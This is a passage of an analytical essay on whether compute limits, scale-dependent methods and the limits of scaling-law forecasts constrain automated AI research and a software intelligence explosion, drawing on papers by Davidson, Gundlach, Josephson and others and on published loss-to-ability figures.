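All the ceilings in the table assume that labour and compute currently matter equally. A commenter on the forum version challenges this by imagining an industry with today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who is as able as the median employee but thinks at a tenth of the speed. If the formula applied to this industry, no number of brilliant colleagues could make progress more than a few times as fast as Bob alone. But real laboratories are obviously much faster than that.

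Davidson answers that the formula fits the present better than it fits Bob's industry. Laboratories now pay very high salaries for good researchers, and those researchers ask for more compute, so both inputs must be valuable, whereas Bob could not use the compute already available. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that both inputs have some value, not that they matter equally.

The ceiling depends heavily on the relative weights of compute and research effort. A laboratory that spends well divides its money in proportion to how much each input matters, so spending is a guide to the weights. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute takes 59% to 75% of research spending. With those weights, a ρ of −0.2 gives a ceiling of 4 to 14, compared with 32 for an even split. If compute had a third of the weight, the ceiling would be 243.

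The commenter's historical argument is stronger. Over 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude and the labour by three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, the value of extra compute should have collapsed. With an even split of spending at the start and a ρ of −0.4, the formula predicts that compute would now account for 1% to 2% of research spending, but the actual share is more than half. Another commenter objects that laboratories would have bought more compute per researcher anyway because it became so much cheaper, but shares of spending already take prices into account. Davidson accepts that this evidence points to a ρ above −0.2 if the input is raw compute.

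The argument is much weaker if the input is frontier experiments. Davidson guesses that their number has stayed about the same or fallen slightly, while labour has grown about tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. With the same starting point and a ρ of −0.4, the formula predicts that experiments would account for about 72% of spending, which is within Ho and Whitfill's range. This match is weak evidence because the even starting split is arbitrary, but it shows that the historical data rule out only the simpler version of the bottleneck.

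Another of the commenter's thought experiments is, in Davidson's view, probably the strongest argument against the frontier version. The commenter imagines a company with OpenAI's resources whose employees think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median. It might make progress at a tenth of the speed. By symmetry, the commenter argues, employees who were ten times faster and all as good as the best should make OpenAI about ten times as fast. But this symmetry assumes much of what the thought experiment is meant to prove, because it doesn't hold when inputs are complements. At a ρ of −0.4, a tenth of the labour makes progress 4.1 times slower, while ten times the labour makes it only 2.4 times faster.

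### Shortages of three kinds of compute

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes between the compute a laboratory uses for experiments, for running AI researchers (inference) and for training. In its model, the strength of the self-improvement loop depends on the product of two effects: how much a more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, and how much those algorithms raise the next AI's capability. A shortage of any of the three kinds of compute weakens one of these effects.

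When compute is short, making AI researchers more capable does less to increase discovery. Too little experimental compute leaves them waiting for tests, and too little inference compute limits how many can work at once. On fixed hardware these uses compete, because a chip running an AI researcher is unavailable for experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

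More inference does not always bring much more progress. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' costs included the GPUs for their experiments, so a lack of compute probably didn't stop them. They seem to have run out of ideas, which suggests that extra labour of the same quality can lose its value even when experiments are available. However, the data on the agents' progress come from a single run.

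When training compute is scarce, better algorithms do less to raise capability. In the simplest case, capability is software efficiency multiplied by training compute, and better algorithms always help. The paper contrasts this with an extreme case in which an algorithm helps only if the training run is large enough to use it. With efficiency A and training compute T, capability is then the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. If T stays at 100, capability cannot exceed 10,000, however good the algorithms become. Which real methods behave this way is an empirical question. The paper suggests that researchers may have found so many methods suited to large runs only because their training runs kept growing, and that an AI restricted to fixed compute might look for methods suited to small runs.

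The paper calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, although both are among its authors, and it avoids choosing a production function. It relies instead on its 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but the data behind that threshold come from years when the supply of AI chips roughly tripled each year. If the supply stopped growing and experiments became scarce, each one-point gain in AI capability would probably raise research productivity by less. A laboratory could therefore pass the threshold and later fall below it.

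To measure directly how well researchers can substitute for compute, the paper suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Answers about doubling could hardly distinguish a ceiling of two from no ceiling. The paper's other proposal, a version of Ho and Whitfill's randomised experiment with AI agents in place of people, is more promising because a laboratory could increase the number of agents a thousandfold, and the predictions differ widely at that level.

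Tadepalli also uses an elasticity below 1, but this one measures how well research tasks that AI can do make up for tasks that only people can do. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, unlimited AI labour could raise research output about sixfold if AI can do half the tasks and about 370-fold if it can do 90%. This limit rises as AI learns to do more tasks, so it need not prevent an explosion. Learning the exact elasticity would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45%.

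Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. Tadepalli writes that experimental compute, one of the largest potential bottlenecks, "appears nowhere in the model". An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, but this result holds only if experiments never run short. If research also needed a fixed supply of experiments that labour could not replace, every simulation would have a ceiling, and none would meet Tadepalli's definition of an explosion.

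### New chips in these models

None of these models distinguishes between generations of chips. Whitfill and Wu convert each GPU to a price per FLOP, so in their analysis the H100 differs from the chip before it only in providing cheaper compute. In the production function, when ρ is −0.2, doubling compute raises the ceiling from 32 to 64 times the present pace, whether the laboratory buys chips that are twice as fast or doubles the number of old ones.

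Strong evidence of a compute bottleneck would therefore support the claim that self-improvement needs more FLOP to keep accelerating, but it would give us almost no information about whether the FLOP have to come from new chips. The formulas contain no term for the memory in a linked group of chips or the speed of its links. They would give the same result for a laboratory whose experiments run only on a 72-chip rack as for one that could run them on older servers with the same total FLOP.

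## Whether the most valuable methods show their worth only at large scale

Davidson's case against a compute bottleneck depends on small experiments identifying the methods that will work best in large models. If the most valuable methods look useless in small tests, automated researchers without much compute will discard them, and adding more researchers will only make this happen faster.

Researchers measure the value of a method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. A method is scale-dependent if its gain grows with training compute. In the extreme case, the method harms a small model, with a gain below 1, but has a gain well above 1 in a large model.

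### How a better method can fail a small test

Suppose the old method has a loss of aC^−α and the new one a loss of bC^−β, where C is training compute as a multiple of the smallest test's compute. Let b/a be 1.1, so the new method starts with a loss 10% higher, and let β − α be 0.01, so its loss falls slightly faster. The losses are equal when C^0.01 = 1.1, which gives C = 1.1^100, or about 14,000. If the smallest test costs $100, a test large enough for the new method to match the old one costs $1.4 million.

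The table continues the example with an α of 0.05 and a smallest test of 10^16 FLOP, which a chip running at 10^15 FLOP per second could finish in ten seconds.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss of the new method, relative to the old | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 10% higher | 0.15 |
| 10^18 | 5% higher | 0.37 |
| 1.4 × 10^20 | Equal | 1 |
| 10^22 | 4% lower | 2.4 |
| 10^24 | 9% lower | 5.9 |
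| 10^26 | 13% lower | 15 |

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, as saying that researchers there look at many ideas, try the ones that seem to work at small scale at medium scale, and then move those that still work into larger experiments. The new method in the table would fail the small-scale test, so nobody would run the later tests that it would pass.

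A more careful laboratory would test at two sizes. It would find that the new method's disadvantage shrank from 10% to 5% between 10^16 and 10^18 FLOP, and could calculate where the curves would cross. But small errors would greatly change that forecast. If the laboratory measured the difference between the exponents as 0.005 instead of 0.01, it would expect the new method to need 190 million times the compute of the smallest test to catch up. If it measured 0.015, it would expect only 575 times. An error of just over 2% in the larger test is enough to cause either mistake. In this example, researchers could use small experiments to predict the crossing, but only if they measured losses very precisely and the curves kept their shape.

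Curves can cross because small models benefit from built-in assumptions about their data. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) explains that a small model lacks the capacity to learn all the structure in its data, so it helps to build some of it in by hand. But no such assumption fits real data exactly, so with enough compute and data, a model with fewer assumptions learns more. A good method can also fail a test because something it depends on is not ready, such as the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters or the software that spreads the work across chips.

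The opposite mistake, favoring a method that works only at small scale, is also common. Anson Ho of Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Automated researchers who tested thousands of ideas on small models would therefore produce a long list of apparent successes, and the laboratory would still need large runs to find out which ones worked at large scale.

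### The XLab study

Henry Josephson's team at XLab looked for scale-dependent methods among those developers already use. They compared successive models within four families: OpenAI's early GPT models, variants of Google's BERT, Meta's Llama, and DeepSeek's models. They assumed that models in one family learn from similar data, so that improvements not due to size come mostly from better methods. A method's benefits seemed to depend on compute if it appeared only in the largest models, but not if it appeared in small ones too.

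The team then trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2 with and without some of these methods. Josephson describes a model of about 165 million parameters, while the paper by Sanderson and colleagues gives results for two models of about 50 million and 110 million. The team trained each model for 50,000 steps and compared how many steps each took to reach the same loss.

| Method | What it does | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
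|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Shares stored results between parts of the attention step | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compares each token with only some of the earlier ones | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Encode the distance between tokens | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention | | 3.48 | 1.80 |

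The first two methods behaved like the new method in the crossing example, since they harmed the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one. The paper may understate this, because the gain of 0.96 it reports for sparse attention in the larger model looks like an error. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42 in that model, compared with 3.54 without modification, and by the paper's definition a method that reaches a lower loss in the same number of steps has a gain above 1.

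The combined gain of about 3.5, which Josephson presents as progress available at any scale, comes from the smaller model. The gain fell to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size. The methods the team calls compute-independent may therefore lose value with scale, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Josephson contrasts the 3.5-fold gain with gains of 10 to 50 times or more from compute-dependent methods, and guesses that these methods account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. But the team took the figures for the large gains from other publications rather than measuring them, and Josephson notes that nearly all the compute-dependent advances they found were the transformer and some of its derivatives. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind almost all modern language models. It uses attention to process all the tokens in a passage at once,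 whereas earlier designs read them one at a time.

Sanderson and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain in compute efficiency at 20 to 50 times, using translation results from the 2017 paper that introduced it. The best earlier English-to-German result came from a group of models that took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and a small transformer beat it with 3.3 × 10^18, about a 23rd as much. For English to French, a larger transformer took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP and roughly matched a group of older models that had taken 52 times as much. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of many published models, gives a lower estimate of 7.2 times, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

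These figures undercut the conclusion Josephson draws from them, that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. An H100 running at full speed could train the small transformer in under an hour. A commenter on the forum version of Josephson's article points out that the transformer, mixtures of experts and multi-query attention all first appeared in experiments of around 10^19 FLOP, about seven orders of magnitude below today's largest training runs. Researchers could also have predicted the benefits of multi-query attention without a large experiment. It reduces how much data a chip must read to produce each token, and anyone can calculate that reduction in advance for a model of any size.

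The XLab study is therefore good evidence that some methods gain value with scale, but not that researchers needed large-scale experiments to find them.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested scale dependence more directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern transformer and found that most had increased efficiency by a factor of less than 2. All the gains, including the one from replacing the older design, multiply to 21.7, but the measured total was only 7.9 because the improvements partly overlapped. Even after adding estimates from other research for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens,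 they could explain a gain of less than 100 times.

They then trained three kinds of model, at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. These were the modern transformer, a transformer with components from around 2017, and an LSTM, the leading design before transformers, which reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, an estimate of the part that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The remaining loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the modern transformer, C^−0.089 for the older transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM.

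So the switch from LSTMs to transformers made the curve steeper, while later improvements to the transformer mostly shifted it. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the compute of a notable model in 2023, and estimated these gains:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | Yes |
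| All other improvements | 2.6 times | Assumed not to |
| Total | About 3,360 times | |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural one for gains that multiply.

But the fitted curves also show that small tests were enough to recognise the transformer, the most valuable scale-dependent method on record, even though they understated how good it would become. The published coefficients imply that the LSTM and transformer curves cross at about 10^13 FLOP, which an H100 could perform in a hundredth of a second. That is below the range the researchers fitted, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the transformer was clearly ahead in every comparison they report. The final experiments took three days in total on eight V100s, a chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2017.

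The balance between model size and data is a better example of what small tests can miss. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it.

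By the formula in Gundlach and colleagues' paper, the two recommendations differ in efficiency by about 1% at 10^19 FLOP, so no direct comparison at that scale would have revealed the mistake in the older one. The newer one is 3.4 times as efficient at 10^22 FLOP and roughly 45 times as efficient at 10^25.

Yet small experiments could have prevented the mistake. Later research, summarised by Gundlach and colleagues, traced it partly to avoidable choices in the original small runs, such as not counting some of the model's parameters and using the same warm-up period for every model size. In this case, researchers with enough skill could have made up for a lack of compute, but nobody did until developers had already trained large models the wrong way.

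### How much the result depends on extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so their estimate for 2023 extends the trend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Ho calls this kind of extrapolation heroic. Changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by up to 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gives a total gain of between 485 and 35,860 times. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout this range. In the first version of the paper, which MIT FutureTech summarised, their share was 91% for a training run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

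The LSTM curve may also be too flat, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and much less time on large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might improve how LSTMs scale, which would shrink the transformer's advantage.

A commenter on a forum post that relied on the paper also objected that the paper tested only six innovations, while the field has produced more than 40. The commenter listed techniques from DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 that the experiments left out, including mixtures of experts with hundreds of small sub-networks, multi-head latent attention, and predicting several tokens at once. Another is Muon, a newer procedure for adjusting a model's parameters, which the commenter says doubles training efficiency by itself.

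A member of the research team replied that these techniques fall outside the period the paper tries to explain, which ends in 2023. That is a fair defence, but it limits what we can conclude from the paper about self-improvement now. If many recent techniques work at every size, an automated researcher with modest compute could find more like them. But multiplying the techniques' individual gains would overstate the total, as it did in the paper's experiments.

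Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the case for scale dependence by assuming that mixtures of experts give a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. Their estimates differ widely, at 7 times for 10^22 FLOP and 20 times for 10^20 FLOP, but both are larger than twofold.

The same essay uses figures from the paper to estimate how fast algorithms would have improved without growing compute. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold along the actual path of growing training runs, but only 155-fold for a run fixed at 10^18 FLOP. It doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer.

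That slowdown, from doubling efficiency every 7 months to every 13, would reduce the returns to software research, r, to 54% of their former value. Davidson and Houlden reduced r to 56% to account for losing access to new hardware scales. They based their estimate on image recognition, and the evidence from language models supports it, though both figures are rough. That evidence would support a much larger reduction only if the transformer was a lucky discovery that researchers on fixed hardware should not expect to repeat.

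### Gains from data

Better data also contributes to progress, alongside compute and model design. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data, but they cite a later experiment by Patel and Han (September 2026) that did. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took one published method of building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain, and six years of better models gave a 3.7-fold gain.

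If data is the main source of progress, self-improvement on limited hardware is more promising. Automated researchers could try thousands of ways of filtering text and measure the results in small models. Patel and Han also found that the gains from data and models were largely independent, so a laboratory could work on each separately.

But a test at 10^19 FLOP cannot detect gains that appear only in larger runs. The new method in the crossing example would have a gain of 0.6 at that size, so it would appear worse than the old method, even though its gain at 10^26 FLOP is 15. Some real improvements also show little benefit in small runs. Techniques that stabilize large training runs do little for a small run that is already stable, and techniques that save memory have little value when the model fits easily.

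The experiment also did not measure the effect of the two changes that mattered most in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, because Patel and Han used only transformers and chose the best balance between model size and data for each one. They warn against concluding that research on models was unimportant, because much of it made larger amounts of compute usable.

The gain from better data may also shrink with scale. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a great deal, while a large model can absorb more text of mixed quality. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper Forethought cites, reports that filtering helps when compute is small but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. The 12-fold gain is therefore a poor guide to what better data would do for a leading model.

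Even so, some evidence suggests that data matters at the largest scales. Ho points out that AI abilities improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little, which scale-dependent methods alone would not explain. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* explains that text from the whole internet contains a lot of gossip and very little advanced mathematics, so a model needs enormous capacity before it learns the mathematics well. If developers choose or create data that concentrates on the skills they want, a much smaller model can learn them.

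Reinforcement learning, which none of these experiments covered, may depend on scale more than pretraining does. Training can reward successful attempts only if the model sometimes solves the problem. With 64 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 5% of the time will solve the problem at least once in 96% of batches. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts will do so in only about one batch in 16,000, and will learn almost nothing. A researcher who tried the method only on the weaker model would reasonably abandon it. Ho thinks that training a model of GPT-2's size to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time. Forethought thinks such methods probably depend on scale, but finds no conclusive measurements.

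### Whether mid-sized experiments are enough

Davidson argues in the Forethought paper on compute bottlenecks that researchers can address the problem of scale by extrapolating from smaller runs. Josephson accepts that mid-sized experiments, guided by theory and researchers' judgement, probably give enough information to identify promising scale-dependent methods, but answers that the meaning of "small" has shifted. Leading laboratories now call an experiment small if it uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. A hundred H100s running at full speed for a week perform about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 2,600 times the training compute of the larger transformer in the 2017 paper.

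If mid-sized experiments have to keep growing, a fixed stock of chips will eventually be too small for them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides some evidence on how fast such experiments have grown. Barnett estimated how much compute was needed to develop each of 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A team limited to eight H100s, or to the total compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, could have developed about half of them. Among the innovations that used significant resources, the compute needed doubled each year.

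This gives both Davidson and Josephson some support. The requirement did grow, as Josephson says. But Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Relative to those models, the experiments behind new methods therefore shrank by about half each year, which is the trend Davidson's argument depends on. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, but he counts innovations without considering how much each contributed. If the half that needed more compute provided most of the gains, a limit would slow progress more than the count suggests.

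On fixed hardware, missing a method in small tests also matters less than it first seems. If a new method outperforms the old one only in training runs larger than a laboratory can carry out, the laboratory will not discover it, but could not have benefited from it either. The laboratory does lose out if it misses a method that starts to outperform the old one at a scale between a normal experiment and a full training run.

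The crossing example gives a rough limit on that loss. Suppose a laboratory tests every idea at a thousandth the size of its full run and rejects whatever does worse than the old method. With the exponents in the example, any method it wrongly rejects would have given at most a 4-fold gain in the full run. If the exponents differed by as much as those of the LSTM and the transformer, the limit would be about 15-fold. Losing a 15-fold gain is serious, and a laboratory might make the same mistake with several methods, but it could catch many of these mistakes by measuring slopes instead of testing at a single size.

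As compute grows, a useless method may become valuable, and its advantage also becomes easier to see. Forethought imagines a world that had never discovered the transformer. By 2026, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM there by a factor of about 100 instead of 1,000, so a researcher would hardly need good judgement to notice the advantage. More compute can therefore partly replace the skill of recognising a good idea early.

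Forethought argues that scale dependence could therefore make a software intelligence explosion either more likely or less likely. If each new scale makes new methods useful, past progress is an unreliable guide to what researchers could find on a fixed but much larger stock of chips. If an explosion began after training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP, there might be many methods still to find that had no value at 10^27 FLOP.

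## What scaling experiments can reveal that was not known in advance

If some methods have no value below 10^27 FLOP, a laboratory will want to know about them before it pays for a larger run. Its main tool is the scaling experiment, in which researchers train a series of models, each with perhaps ten times the compute of the last. They fit a curve to the results and use it to predict how the next model will perform. They call the series a ladder and each model a rung. If the next rung's result falls on the curve, they have more reason to trust the curve at larger sizes.

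### Predicting a loss

Suppose a laboratory trains four models and measures these losses:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Drop from the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.700 | |
| 10^20 | 2.400 | 0.300 |
| 10^21 | 2.190 | 0.210 |
| 10^22 | 2.043 | 0.147 |

Each drop is 70% of the one before. If that continues, the next two drops will be 0.103 and 0.072, giving a loss of 1.940 at 10^23 FLOP and 1.868 at 10^24. These and all later drops would add up to 0.343, so the loss would never fall below 1.70. The formula is L = E + A × C^−b, where E is this floor (the part of text that no model can predict) and b is about 0.155. Training all four models takes about 1% of the compute of the 10^24 run they are used to predict.

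The predicted loss depends on the choice of formula. A scaling law without a floor, fitted to the last two models, predicts 1.906 at 10^23 FLOP and 1.778 at 10^24. The laboratory could find out which formula works better by training the model at 10^23, which takes a tenth of the compute of the larger run.

OpenAI made forecasts like this for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. It used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, and models trained with at most a thousandth to predict how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve. But the method failed on a test called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise given the odds, whatever its outcome. Larger models had done steadily worse on the test, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

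### The dispute over sudden abilities

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that loss fell smoothly as models grew, while some abilities appeared abruptly. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered under 1% of three-digit additions correctly. The 13-billion-parameter model answered about 8% correctly, and the 175-billion-parameter model answered 80%.

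In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In results from five families of models, they found tasks on which scores stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose. One task asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Models trained with up to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP did no better than guessing, and some researchers had suspected that the models' design was at fault. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, then beat chance when trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

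Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness with which abilities appear in larger models comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits, and three increasingly large models get each digit right with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average number of correct digits rises steadily, from 5 to 7 to 9. The share of answers with every digit right goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%, which looks like a sudden jump.

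"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, and the improvement with model size became smooth. Larger test sets also showed that small models did slightly better than chance, which smaller test sets had been too coarse to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities involved one of two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

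This explains many of the jumps, but it helps with forecasting only if researchers know the smooth measure before they train the large model. They could have chosen one in advance for arithmetic, but it is harder to define partial credit for a new training method. The strict score is also often the one that matters, because a single false step makes a proof invalid.

Schaeffer and colleagues described another problem with multiple-choice tests in a later paper. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.10 to 0.20 but raises that of one wrong answer from 0.05 to 0.25. Its score on the question falls from one to zero because the wrong answer is now more likely than the correct one. To forecast the score, researchers have to forecast the probability of each wrong answer as well as that of the correct answer.

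Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried another approach in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). When they trained small models further on examples of a task, the ability appeared at a smaller scale, and with more examples it appeared at a smaller scale still. They fitted this shift and extended it back to zero examples to estimate the scale at which the ability would appear without the extra training. On four standard tests, they could in some cases predict whether it would appear in models with up to four times the compute of those they had used, which is useful but covers less than one tenfold increase in compute.

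### How often task scores follow a curve

The best count comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found that scores followed a predictable trend on 39% of them. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear pattern. Small changes in how researchers ran the experiment could also make a predictable task unpredictable.

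Studies that choose their tasks and settings more carefully report better results. Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (2024) made forecasts from a series of small models that took 1% as much compute to train as the target models. The forecasts were within two percentage points of the actual scores on four multiple-choice tasks, but missed by an average of 6.9 points on four others. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple (2025) kept the ratio of training text to model size constant and found that a simple power law described accuracy on several popular tests for models with up to 17 billion parameters.

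Both findings can be right, because some tasks are predictable under controlled conditions but nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones. The Apple study also kept its training method much the same, whereas developers change theirs all the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several kinds of curve by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. On three of four measures, two separate straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast, which nobody could have derived from the line for ordinary models alone.

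### What appeared at each loss

Pachocki's essay, which proposed loss as a common measure, also connects losses to abilities. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, explain that OpenAI measured 13 of its models, before any reinforcement learning, on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. The abilities in the table come from 杨's (2026) account on the Chinese technology site DoNews, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*. The middle column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token.

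| Loss | Probability of the correct token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful reasoning in written steps |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to mathematical problems that had been open for years |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (forecast) | 50% to 51% | New abilities, some of which nobody can yet test |

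These small steps compound over a long text. When the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the typical probability of each correct token rises by only seven percentage points, but the probability of a whole 100-token passage rises by a factor of e^15, or about three million. Schaeffer's ten-digit example works the same way, and a long proof has many more places to go wrong than a ten-digit number.

Unlike the other forecasts in the table, the one for 0.68 to 0.70 is that something important will appear, without specifying what. overfeed.news quotes OpenAI as expecting "further transformative capabilities" in that range. According to 杨, Pachocki acknowledged that nobody knows the floor of the loss on this text, and that small improvements may matter more as models approach it. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the remaining reducible loss if the floor is 0.60, but 15% if it is 0.30.

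Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Yudkowsky responded that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would fall where on this scale. The remark describes public forecasts accurately, but it is somewhat unfair to the forecasters, because OpenAI had not published the scale and only its own staff could have made a prediction in those terms. Forecasters elsewhere could predict when AI would solve open problems in mathematics, but not the loss at which it would do so.

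Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, takes what sounds like the opposite view. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that loss "can be used to forecast the strength of a model after its pretraining".

A laboratory can predict how strong its next model will be overall without knowing which new abilities it will have. For example, it can predict from a series of smaller training runs that the model will reach a loss of 0.76, and from its earlier models that such a model will be stronger overall than one at 0.80. But it can't tell from either prediction that models begin to solve open mathematical problems at 0.76. It learns that by giving the model some open problems. A general score summarises existing tests, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has written a test for.

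Other developers couldn't simply adopt the mapping OpenAI found. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, explains that each laboratory measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. A loss of 0.76 at Anthropic might correspond to 0.70 or 0.80 at OpenAI. Mowshowitz also warns that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, and notes that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

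### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan adds that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The figures in oaoage show how much this leaves out. The last column is Anthropic's own index of general ability.

| Model | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1, a reasoning model, scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic found the same thing in its own models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

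The statement that groundbreaking mathematics appeared near a loss of 0.76 therefore applies to a model trained with the reinforcement learning methods of 2026. With the methods of 2023, the same pretrained model might have shown no such ability. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pretraining hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress in that time came from post-training. Someone who tested GPT-4 in 2023 would have greatly underestimated what a model with that loss could do.

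OpenAI's chart also doesn't show how predictable the losses were, because it plots them against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see them plotted against training compute. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can fit a scaling law to the losses and check whether the later models followed it.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a test of whether a developer can predict a jump in a model's abilities. In March, after using Claude Opus 4.6 to look for security flaws in Firefox, Anthropic wrote that the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and that this gap was unlikely to last long. In April it reported that Mythos Preview had produced working exploits 181 times on a test where Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic said it had not trained the model specifically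 for this, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Anthropic had publicly said it expected a change in this direction, but not when the change would come, how large it would be, or at what loss it would appear. Anthropic may have had early results from Mythos Preview when it wrote the March warning, in which case the warning was a hint about a model it already had.

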